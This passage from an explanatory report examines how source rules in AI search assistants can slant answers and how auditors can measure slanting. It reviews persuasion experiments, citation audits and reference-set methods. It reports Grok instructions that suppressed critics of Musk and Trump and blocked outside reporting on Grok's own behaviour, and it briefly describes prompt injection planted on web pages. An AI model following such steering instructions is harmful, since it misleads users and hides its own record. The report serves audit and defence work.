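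The test can't show whether licences steer answers, because the tools had to identify an article from an excerpt rather than choose sources for an open question. A provider could cite its licensing partners badly and still use them more often than their rivals. A better test would ask ordinary news questions and compare how often licensed and unlicensed publishers of similar quality appear, ideally before and after a deal.

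### Courts, governments and safety filters

Legal removals can be much narrower than blocking a whole site. In the European Union, people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The page stays in the index and can still come up for other queries, so an auditor who suspects such a removal should also search by subject. Google has long put a notice on some results pages when it has removed a link after a copyright complaint. An assistant that summarizes the remaining results may leave out the notice.

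A government can both deter people from publishing, which shrinks the candidate pool, and order search engines to drop pages. Search engines in mainland China remove results that the authorities prohibit, so an assistant that relied on one of them would have the same gaps even if its developer added no rules of its own.

A July 2026 study by the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested when models refuse requests, not which sources they may use. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes how ten commercial models were given seven kinds of request, such as writing critical pamphlets or limericks and listing reasons to join a protest. For a user in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan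 and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude, for instance, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king. The board couldn't determine why, but suggested that biased training data or the companies' concerns about liability might be responsible.

The same story mentions a study in *Nature* in which university researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers attributed the difference to training data that governments had influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to change chatbots' answers. Neither study shows a government removing a source from an AI search. Researchers could test for that by comparing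 the pages returned for the same question in different countries or through different search engines.

Providers and search companies also run their own filters. Some block malware and fraud. Others look for prompt injection, which is text on a web page that gives instructions to any AI model that reads it, such as to recommend a particular product. These filters remove pages for their content, but they protect users from someone else's attempt at steering. Companies have good reason to keep the details private, because attackers could use them to evade the filters.

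### When a source rule amounts to steering

An assistant without source rules would rely on its ranker to select sources, which would give more influence to the people who put the most effort into gaming rankings. The allowed list for semaglutide would keep out a lot of bad medical advice. Publishers are entitled to withhold or sell their work, and a provider can't ignore a valid court order. Critics of a particular rule can accept all of this and still doubt that its stated reason explains what it removes.

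Secrecy is a poor test of whether a rule slants answers, although it is what people tend to object to first. An ordinary spam filter can be secret, and Grok's answers about Musk would have been just as slanted if xAI had announced its February instruction.

The direction of a rule is much better evidence. One way to check it is to imagine a page of the same quality that reaches the opposite conclusion, and ask whether the rule would let it through. Under the February instruction, an article that cleared Musk of spreading misinformation would have passed, while an equally careful one that accused him would not. The semaglutide list would reject both a blog that praised the drug and one that attacked it. It could still produce a slant if the five approved sites shared a mistaken view, but that would be steering only if somebody had chosen them for that view. (A ranking system can also favor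 one side without anybody having written a rule.)

The July line about the media is harder to judge. It applies to all media opinions, so it favors one side only if those opinions tend to lean the other way, as Musk evidently thought they did. His complaints make it more likely that xAI wanted to move the answers in a particular direction, and the New York Times found that the answers did move, but the wording alone wouldn't establish either point.

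If a rule benefits whoever set it, that is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the rule steers answers. A bank that blocks fake copies of its own website benefits, and so do its customers. A rule can also steer answers without benefiting its author. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, the employee who wrote the February instruction was trying to help, and Musk and Trump stood to gain.

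Another Grok rule, also from July 2025, shows how these considerations can conflict. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded with an instruction, reproduced in Willison (2025), that told Grok not to trust what outsiders write about its identity, its behavior or what it prefers, and to avoid searching the web or X when a question concerns these subjects. xAI later added "even when asked". The company published the rule and had a real error to fix, but a rule about Grok's name would have been enough. Because the rule also covers Grok's behavior, a user who asks what Grok did that July will get an answer that draws on none of the press coverage, if Grok follows the rule.

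## Estimating how much a slanted answer moves its readers

A source rule can slant an answer without changing anyone's mind, because readers may distrust the answer or already hold firm views. Researchers have run experiments to measure how far people's views shift, mostly with search engines. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), the best-known paper, reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters and concludes that a search company could influence many elections with impunity.

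### Five experiments with a mock search engine

The first three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego. Epstein and Robertson wanted voters with no opinion of the candidates, so they asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results on five pages, and chose again.

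Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favorable to Gillard first and those most favorable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favored neither. Epstein and Robertson then counted the people in the two slanted groups who chose the candidate their ranking favored. If x people did so before the search and x′ did so afterwards, the *vote manipulation power*, or VMP, is

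VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment x was 31 and x′ was 46, so the VMP was 48%.

A quarter of the people in the slanted groups noticed the slant. For the third experiment, Epstein and Robertson therefore masked it by swapping the results in positions 3 and 28, which put one page favorable to the other candidate near the top. Nobody showed any awareness of the slant, and the VMP was still 37%. It was 37% again when 2,100 Americans took the masked version online. Noticing the slant didn't protect people either: the VMP was 45% among the 120 online participants who noticed and 36% among the rest. (The experimenters asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, so they probably missed some who noticed.)

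The fifth experiment was the most realistic, since its participants knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted and showed them rankings that favored Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The VMP fell to 10.6%, and only ten people seemed to notice the slant.

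### What a shift of 20% means

According to the paper's abstract, slanted rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". This figure is the VMP, which is a percentage of the favored candidate's initial supporters, not of all voters. If 100 voters are initially split 50–50, a VMP of 20% raises the favored candidate's total from 50 votes to 60, a gain of ten percentage points. If they are initially split evenly among three candidates, the same VMP raises the total from 33 votes to 40, a gain of about seven points.

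In the American online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the slanted groups chose the favored candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards, a gain of 19 percentage points. In India, the number rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, a gain of less than four points.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig calls the published results "strongly exaggerated". She argues that VMP adds up the shifts toward every candidate, although a real manipulator would favor only one. She imagines three groups of 600 people and three candidates who start with equal support. If each group saw a ranking that favored a different candidate and raised that candidate's votes from 200 to 420, the VMP would be 110%, so it can't be a share of voters. For India, she calculates that the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate.

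Zweig also traces the 20% figure to the Indian experiment. Epstein and Robertson recalculated its VMP after removing 56 people who had reacted against the slant. Zweig takes these to be people who initially supported the favored candidate and then switched away. The counts fit her reading, because without those 56 the favored candidates had 672 initial supporters, and a rise from 672 to 805 is 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson reasoned that a search company could identify such people and not show them slanted rankings. But the recalculation includes everyone who moved toward the favored candidate and nobody who moved away, so it would give a positive figure even if people had changed their minds at random. Even after the removal, the increase is only about six percentage points.

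Epstein has also often cited a figure of 80%. Zweig places it in the Indian study, but the paper reports it for moderate Republicans in the American one. Her objection applies either way. Epstein and Robertson looked at many overlapping groups, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

Zweig is less convincing about elections. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn as

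W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. Zweig rejects this because VMP combines two manipulations, but for two evenly matched candidates the formula works. Suppose i is 80%, u is 10% and the VMP is 25%. Of every 100 voters, eight are undecided and online, and the ranking turns a 4–4 split among them into 5–3. Only one voter has changed sides, but the margin has moved by two, as the formula predicts, because one candidate loses the vote that the other gains. The paper's mistake is to describe VMP as the share of undecided voters "who can be swayed", which here would be 25% when the true share is one in eight.

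She also complains that the analysis ignores the control group, which moved toward Gillard even without a slanted ranking. In the online experiment, this makes little difference overall. Gillard gained 25 points when the ranking favored her, and Abbott gained 13 when it favored him. Correcting for the control group's drift changes those gains to 18 for Gillard and 19 for Abbott. The Indian experiment had no control group.

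The group has continued to report relative increases. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the series, even says the 2015 experiments showed that bias can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which is the misreading Zweig warned about.

### Repeating the experiment

Epstein and his collaborators have reproduced the effect several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson et al., 2017) used the 2015 British election and found a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 39%. Warnings reduced the effect, and an alternating list of results eliminated it.

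Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, studied topics other than elections. They asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence and fracking are each useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic could take part. The data are from March 2016, so they can't show whether people have since become warier of search results.

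| Experiment | People in slanted groups | Reported increase | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, San Diego, no mask | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, mild mask | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online, stronger mask | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Epstein and Li, artificial intelligence | 246 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
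| Fracking | 286 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The gain is by far the smallest in India, where people had the most other information. That could be because they knew the candidates, because they had three to choose from, or because the experimenters knew less about Indian politics when they ranked the pages. The experimenters hired a local consultant partway through, and the VMP then rose from 9.5% to 12.3%.

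These experiments all measured opinions immediately after a single search. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might be transient, and speculated that repetition would make it stronger and more stable. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, also from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content can produce increasingly large shifts. If so, single-search experiments would understate the influence of an assistant that someone consults every day.

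### Order and exclusion

A slanted ranking could sway people through order, if they give more weight to what they read first, or through exclusion, if they stop after a few results and never see the other side. Only exclusion resembles a source rule that removes documents. Epstein and Robertson's experiments can't separate the two effects. Every participant could reach all 30 pages, but at least five of the six results on the first page favored one candidate, and people spent most of their time there.

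*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the order of search results alone. The researchers were independent of Epstein's group and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Participants had mild views on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each saw ten results, five for each side, ordered with one of three degrees of bias. Most people's attitudes changed, but the order made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view was more common among the results they examined.

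This is only one study, and ten results may be few enough for people to read both sides whatever the order. But if its finding holds more generally, slanted rankings influence readers mainly by keeping pages out of sight. A source rule does that more thoroughly, because the reader of an AI answer can't go to a second page of results. Many of Enke's participants never thought about the numbers they couldn't see, which suggests that readers wouldn't correct for the missing pages themselves.

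Epstein and Li list *This Is Not What We Ordered* among the papers that have "partially or fully replicated" the search engine manipulation effect. This overstates the support for their own theory, since that paper, by Draws and colleagues, found no effect of ranking. Better independent support comes from earlier studies that Draws and colleagues cite, in which slanted rankings changed people's views on medical treatments and vaccination, though in those studies, too, one side had a majority on the first page.

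To measure exclusion separately, an experimenter has to vary how many results each side gets. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) uses this kind of design. In simulated three-query sessions, the researchers varied the number of opinionated results as well as their rank and visibility. A similar design would work for an assistant if the experimenter controlled the documents it read.

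### A short answer with a stance

An assistant also writes its own text, which can take a side even if the model has read everything. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, by Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), studied an early version of this. In one experiment, participants saw a box above the search results naming either Gillard or Abbott as "the better candidate". The results below the box alternated evenly between the two, but the VMP was 39%, about the same as for a fully slanted list in the earlier experiments. When the list was also slanted, adding a box raised the VMP only from 44% to 49%, which could be chance.

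Another experiment used a simulated Alexa. Participants chose from ten questions about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who had competed in Australia's 2019 election, and heard answers that all favored the same man. The VMP was 44% after one answer, 60% after four and 66% after six. If about half the participants preferred the favored candidate at the start, his support rose by 22, 30 and 33 percentage points, respectively.

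These numbers probably overstate what a source rule could do. The participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. The experimenters also created the two sets of answers by swapping the candidates' names. Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States in one version and Shorten did in the other, so at least one version was almost certainly inaccurate. A model has less room to slant its answers if a source rule leaves it with accurate documents.

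The best evidence on AI summaries comes from a preregistered experiment that an independent team ran with 2,004 American adults (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*). Each person saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. For most participants, it also had a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to use only the 12 results and to emphasize either the benefits or the harms. A control group saw the results without a summary.

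On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable than in the control group, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favorable. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take a typical reader from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile. If opinion was evenly split and roughly bell-shaped, about ten people in 100 would cross the midpoint, which is near the bottom of the range Epstein's group found in the United States.

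Intentions and support for policies moved less consistently. Harm summaries shifted both by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the shifts after benefit summaries were small enough to be due to chance. Placement had little effect. Harm summaries moved attitudes somewhat more at the top of the page than in the middle, but the difference for benefit summaries was not statistically significant, and placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support for either kind. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic.

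The summaries in this experiment were written under instructions to leave out one side, much as Grok's February prompt told it to ignore certain critics. The omitted evidence was still a few lines away on the same page, yet participants' views shifted. An assistant that gives only its answer might therefore have a larger effect than Xu and colleagues measured. However, their participants couldn't click on anything and hadn't chosen the question. People who really wanted to know about raw milk might have read more critically.

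### Whether readers check the sources

Readers could discover some omissions by following an assistant's links and reading further, but few seem to do so. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. In the first answer box experiment by Epstein and colleagues, people who saw a box clicked on 21% fewer results. Even readers who open the cited pages would learn of a missing study only if one of those pages mentioned it.

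Citations may make a slanted answer more persuasive. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying sources in an AI search tool with a version that displayed none. Only the sidebar, which kept the citations in view, increased people's agreement with the claims they were researching. The experiment didn't vary how complete the sources were, so a sidebar might be just as persuasive when a rule has removed half the literature.

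### Changing the sources behind the answer

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing source selection itself in *From SERPs to Sound*. They studied 483 people who used a search results page and listened to an AI-generated podcast, in either order. They made the podcasts with NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents its user supplies. For a slanted podcast about obesity, they told it to focus on "the sources which hold the view that obesity is a disease", or on those that hold the opposite view. A third version balanced the two views.

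Attitudes changed more when the podcast came first. They also changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether cell phone radiation is safe, than on abortion, immigration or gun control. But anyone who heard a slanted podcast also saw a results page with the same slant, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of narrowing the podcast's sources. Wang and colleagues also told the tool which side to discuss, whereas an operator's block list would remove documents without telling the model to take a side.

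None of these experiments removed documents from an assistant's search results and then measured what its users believed. An auditor can still estimate the effect by multiplying how often the source rule changes the answer's stance by how far such a change moves readers. Suppose that removing the three migraine studies turns a warning into a reassurance in 40% of answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Xu and colleagues' benefit and harm summaries left readers about half a standard deviation apart, so the average reader would move by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is a rough guess, because Xu and colleagues' summaries were about raw milk and sweeteners, and readers may know less or care more about a different question.

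Estimating the effect on an election requires more assumptions. With the same shares of online and undecided voters as before, but India's VMP of 10.6%, Epstein and Robertson's formula gives a margin of about 0.8 percentage points, or as little as 0.6 because there were three candidates. That could still decide a very close race. For an assistant, i would have to be the share of voters who ask it about the election, and the slant's effect would have to last despite everything else they read and hear before voting. Rival assistants with a different slant, or none, would reduce the effect further.

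The formula also assumes that a slant exists. In *America's Digital Shield* (2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein said that Google alone had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The experiments can't establish such a number because they measure how people respond to rankings that researchers deliberately slanted. Estimating real votes would also require knowing how slanted Google's results were, how many undecided voters saw them and whether the effect lasted until election day.

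## Measuring which sources are searched, retrieved and cited

To find out whether a real assistant is slanted, someone has to ask it many questions and record which sources it uses. Experiments with deliberately slanted search results can't show this.

Most published audits of AI search measure how reliable the sources are or test how companies can get their pages cited more often. They weren't designed to detect suppression, but an auditor who suspects a source rule can use most of their methods.

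### Setting up an audit

The questions should resemble what people really ask. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) took 11,185 different English queries from a public collection of conversations with AI search engines. They sorted these into 76 topics, kept the 1,325 queries on politics or health, and read through those to find the 432 relevant to the United States. An auditor who suspects, for example, that an assistant protects a food company would also need matching questions about the company's competitors.

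*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the rest of the procedure. In June and July 2026, seven annotators put 20 mental health questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. They worked logged out, in a fresh session, and asked each question five times. They recorded every link, whether in the text, behind a button or in a list at the end, and then reduced each address to its website to count pages from the same site together.

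Small changes to a question can alter the results. When the annotators added "List your Sources.", ChatGPT's average rose from 27 citations per answer to 37, while the other two products hardly changed. On three questions also asked in other languages, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. An auditor should therefore keep the wording, language and location the same for every system. Medians are safer than averages here, because a few of ChatGPT's answers had very long lists of citations. It averaged 32 citations per English answer, but its median was close to the other products' 10 to 12.

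### Overlap, concentration and the share cited

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same question about the additive and migraine. Each cites four pages, and two of those pages are the same. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

The Jaccard index, J, is easy to misread. Here it is one third, although the assistants share half their pages. Two lists of n items each share 2nJ/(1 + J) items.

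The index also depends on whether the auditor counts pages or websites. Almost none of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for Chen and Koudas were in Google's top 50, but half came from websites that appeared there. A block on a whole newspaper would show up in either count, but the removal of one article would show up only in a count of pages.

Concentration is the extent to which an assistant relies on a few websites. A simple measure is the share of citations that go to the top ten, which was 43.6% for the English questions in the mental health audit. The Gini index uses all the websites. If n websites receive x₁ … xₙ citations, with a mean of x̄, then

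G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini index of an assistant's citations is 0 if every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one of many websites receives nearly all of them. If assistant A, over several questions, cites one website seven times and three others once each, its index is 0.45. If assistant B cites four websites three, three, two and two times, its index is 0.10. The calculation leaves out websites that the assistant never cites. If an operator allowed only two websites and the assistant cited each of them five times, the index would be 0, so an auditor should always report the number of cited websites as well.

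The third measure is the share of retrieved pages that the assistant cites. If A's search returned ten pages and A cited four, the share is 40%. Chen and Koudas's averages of 26 pages consulted and three cited give a share of about 12%.

The share of retrieved pages that the model cites can help locate a source rule. A domain block keeps pages out of the retrieved set, while an instruction like Grok's of February 2025 can lower the share of critical pages that the model cites. An auditor can therefore calculate the share separately for favorable and critical pages, as long as the pages are of similar kinds and ranks. The kind of page matters because Chen and Koudas found that, at equal rank, Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds of being cited and comparison pages 0.34 times, though nobody has reported a rule against either.

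### The same questions in different systems

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The systems were Google Search, AI Overviews, Perplexity's search combined with a Grok model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with and without web search. The researchers ran the GPT model through the API, so their "Search GPT" is not the ChatGPT app.

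GPT with search and Google Search had a Jaccard index of 0.25 for the 100 websites that each cited most, which means they shared 40 websites, not 25. AI Overviews and Google Search had an index of 0.68 and shared about 81.

Social media and forums made up 0.1% of sources for GPT with search, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for Google Search. GPT with search relied much more on encyclopedias and other reference works. Either a source rule or a ranker that favors edited text could produce a gap like that. A permanent block on Reddit seems unlikely, since Reddit received 2.2% of the citations from the newer GPT model that Chen and Koudas tested.

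Huang and colleagues also checked whether answers used the sources they cited. They split a sample of answers into single factual statements, about 16 per answer, and divided each cited page into passages of about 100 words. A language model then estimated the probability that each passage supported each statement. A page's score was the highest probability among its passages for each statement, averaged over the statements. Among pages cited in AI Overviews, those from social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, and those with a negative tone scored 14 points below. A reader who saw Reddit among the links would probably overestimate how much of the answer came from it.

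Part of this could be an artifact, because a long page has more passages and so more chances of a good match. When Huang and colleagues averaged the scores of a page's passages instead of taking the best one, most of the disadvantage of short pages disappeared. They don't report the same check for forums. We also can't tell from the scores whether a forum page deserved more weight.

Another of their results shows why an auditor should compare systems on the same questions. AI Overviews appeared for only 58% of the questions, and seemed to draw on their sources less evenly than GPT did. But on the 338 questions for which both systems had usable answers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

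In the largest comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and two traditional ones, Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines listed 10.3. Of all the websites that came up, 38% appeared in both groups and 37% only in the AI engines.

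The 37% is probably an overestimate of how different the AI engines are. Zhang and colleagues collected only the first page of results from Google and Bing, so a website on the second page counted as missing. They also compared six AI engines with only two traditional ones, which gave the AI engines more chances to find unusual websites.

All six AI engines had lower Gini indices than Google and Bing. A lower index normally suggests a wider choice of sources, but 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures for individual engines are probably out of date.

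An auditor has to label the sources to find out which side a skew favors, because overlap and concentration don't measure this. Zhang and colleagues used political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the average source leaned left in all eight engines. That lean could come from the questions, the ratings or what is on the web as easily as from steering by a developer, though someone who had tested only ChatGPT might have attributed it to OpenAI.

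### Replaying questions through the API

Chen and Koudas wanted to know why an engine cites some pages on a website and ignores others. Their 90 days of answers to questions about home internet, ending September 21, 2026, showed only the citations, so they sent the same 651 questions through the APIs again, 13 times on 11 days, and kept the search records. For ChatGPT, these records contain the queries the model wrote and a ranked list of the pages its search returned. Gemini's API gives the queries and the sources used but no ranked list. Chen and Koudas had no repeat runs for Perplexity.

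A replay is useful only if it resembles the original answers. Of the pages the replay cited, 59% had also been cited in the last two weeks of the collection, close to the collection's own repeat rate of 65%. When the model didn't search in the replay, the original answers to the same question had no citations 83% of the time.

Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search, so Chen and Koudas measured how much of the variation in citations that search explained. They compared each page's citation count over the 90 days only with those of other pages on the same website, so that a site's popularity wouldn't distort the result. Fourteen properties of the pages, such as length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8% of the variation. How often the replay retrieved a page and how often it ranked the page in the top five explained 32%. When they shuffled the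 retrieval data among pages of the same website, that figure fell to 0.05%.

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of page properties, because some of that effect passes through retrieval, which comes later in the process. In a second, smaller test on business software, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Still, when an assistant never cites a good article, an auditor can't tell much from the article itself, so it is better to check the search log first. If the article isn't there, the cause is the queries, the index, the ranker or a filter. Otherwise, the cause is a later step.

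As the Tow Center's test suggested, a crawler block doesn't always keep a page out of the answers. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited were on sites whose robots.txt file barred OpenAI's search crawler when they checked.

### How often to repeat the measurements

ChatGPT's citation lists from two runs of the same question on the same day had a Jaccard index of only 0.15, so roughly a quarter of the pages in one list were also in the other. If an assistant cites a migraine study in a quarter of its answers and the runs are independent, the chance that the study is missing from all of five runs is 0.75⁵, or 24%, compared with 0.3% for 20 runs. Five runs are therefore enough for a general picture of an assistant's sources, but they are poor evidence that it has stopped citing a particular page.

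*Ask Again* (2026) points out that the number of runs needed also depends on what the auditor is measuring. An item's presence in an answer varies separately from whether it comes first, and answers based on the same sources can still list different items. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sampled three engines daily and at ten-minute intervals, and found that website rankings were unstable even among the most-cited sites. Sielinski works for IQRush, a vendor in this market with an interest in frequent measurement, but university researchers Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Don't Measure Once*.

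Repeated runs also provide a baseline for comparing systems. If ChatGPT's source lists overlap by 0.15 from one run to the next, an overlap of 0.15 with another assistant's list is no evidence that the two choose sources differently. Huang and colleagues collected only one answer per question from each system, so they lack this baseline, although lists pooled from 11,000 questions should vary much less than lists from single answers.

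Citations also drift over weeks. Chen and Koudas split their 90 days into two-week periods and calculated how much of the variation between a website's pages two periods shared.

| Periods compared | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the same two weeks | 63–67% | 63–67% | 63–67% |
| Two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |

For ChatGPT, about three fifths of the repeatable pattern remained after two weeks and about a fifth after ten weeks. On these figures, an auditor who tracks particular pages should repeat the audit about every two weeks and not rely on results from the previous quarter. Broader patterns, such as the share of citations that go to government websites, probably change more slowly.

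Each round needs several runs. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), whose authors run a company that sells such measurements, proves that nobody can tell chance variation from rapid real change with only one run per round. It also shows that a change in the searches an engine writes for each question can look like drift in its citations. Regular audits would help most if someone suspected a new source rule, because the auditor could compare a sudden fall in one newspaper's citations with the usual drift.

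### The API and the app

The API shows more of the search and retrieval process than the app does, but most people use the app. Chen and Koudas's check on their replay doesn't show whether API results hold for the app, because they also collected the original answers through the API.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a consumer product adds its own systems for retrieving, selecting and citing sources to the underlying model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by running every prompt three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API, using GPT-5.3 Instant in both. The two often cited different sources for the same prompt, even when their answers agreed. Some of ChatGPT's sources were in a side panel that the API doesn't return. The prompts were multiple-choice questions about bias and safety, so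 ordinary searches might give a different result.

How a study defines a citation can greatly change its results. In Chen and Koudas's data, 96% of Perplexity's API answers cited nothing, compared with only one of 380 answers from its app in the mental health audit. The questions were different, and Chen and Koudas counted only links in the answer itself, which may explain much of the gap.

A source rule could also exist only in the app. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used web interfaces because a provider might filter disinformation more strictly there. It is probably best to test both, using the app to see what users get and the API to see the queries and retrieved pages behind similar answers. If the citations from the two barely overlap, the API's search log is weak evidence about the app.

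### When a difference is not an omission

*Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports the results of an audit of election answers that NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, published in Politico Magazine in September 2026. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with prompts involving 12 websites that look like local news but have partisan ties, six on the left and six on the right. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

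Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so those rates are 17 answers and seven. Copilot and Perplexity had 13 each and Claude had 12, which is no real difference. The prompts involved these particular sites, so the 48% isn't an estimate of how often voters come across them. NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It therefore benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the audit.

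Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may not reflect a slant in the chatbots, because NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, the chatbots would have cited both sides at about the same rate per article. To compare two sides, an auditor needs to know how many relevant articles from each were available to cite.

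Differences between systems need the same care in interpretation. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT used the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. This difference would lower a Jaccard index just as if Google had omitted several good newspapers, although most readers would be glad to do without the sites. Close agreement doesn't show that coverage is good either, because two assistants that depend on the same search index will have the same gaps. To judge whether the missing pages mattered, an auditor needs a collection of relevant evidence that doesn't come from either system.

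## Finding relevant evidence that an answer left out

A *reference set* is a collection of relevant evidence that an auditor gathers independently of the assistant under test. The auditor needs one because an answer's sources can't show what other evidence exists.

The usual way to check an AI answer is to compare each sentence with the page it cites. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation organized by the US standards agency NIST, does this in its track on retrieval-augmented generation. A sentence earns one point if the cited passage fully supports it, half a point for partial support and nothing otherwise, and the scores are averaged (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). An accurate, fully cited summary of the seven migraine studies therefore gets a perfect 1.0 despite the three missing reports.

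Comparing an answer with the expected one can also miss conflicting evidence. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) examined 100 combinations of a question and a document collection. In several cases the answer matched the expected one even though the retrieved text contained a direct contradiction, so someone reading only the answer wouldn't know the evidence was disputed. The study is small, and its authors work for the company whose software they tested.

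### Building a reference set

The auditor starts by writing down what counts as relevant, then runs several searches that don't depend on the assistant's index. For the migraine question, the auditor could search a medical database, check the reference lists of review articles and ask headache specialists for studies they know of. The auditor should record which search found each document and mark any documents the assistant couldn't have reached.

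The next step is to break the documents into separate facts, because many documents repeat one another. In the 2025 TREC track, assessors judged search results for 22 broad questions. No system's top 100 passages contained more than 24% of the relevant ones, probably because such questions can have several hundred. A good answer can omit some of these passages as long as it includes the main facts they contain.

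Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, explain how TREC scores this. An assessor reads the relevant documents and writes up to 20 short facts, known as nuggets. The assessor labels each one "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is merely useful, then reads each answer and marks whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

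recall = vital facts fully present in the answer / all vital facts

If each migraine study's result is a vital fact, the answer scores 7/10. But it would also score 7/10 if it had lost any other three studies, so an auditor looking for a slant should calculate recall separately for each side. Here it is 3/6 for the harm reports and 4/4 for the others. (An answer doesn't have to list every study. The auditor could instead make "six of ten studies found harm" a single vital fact, which an answer based on seven studies would get wrong.)

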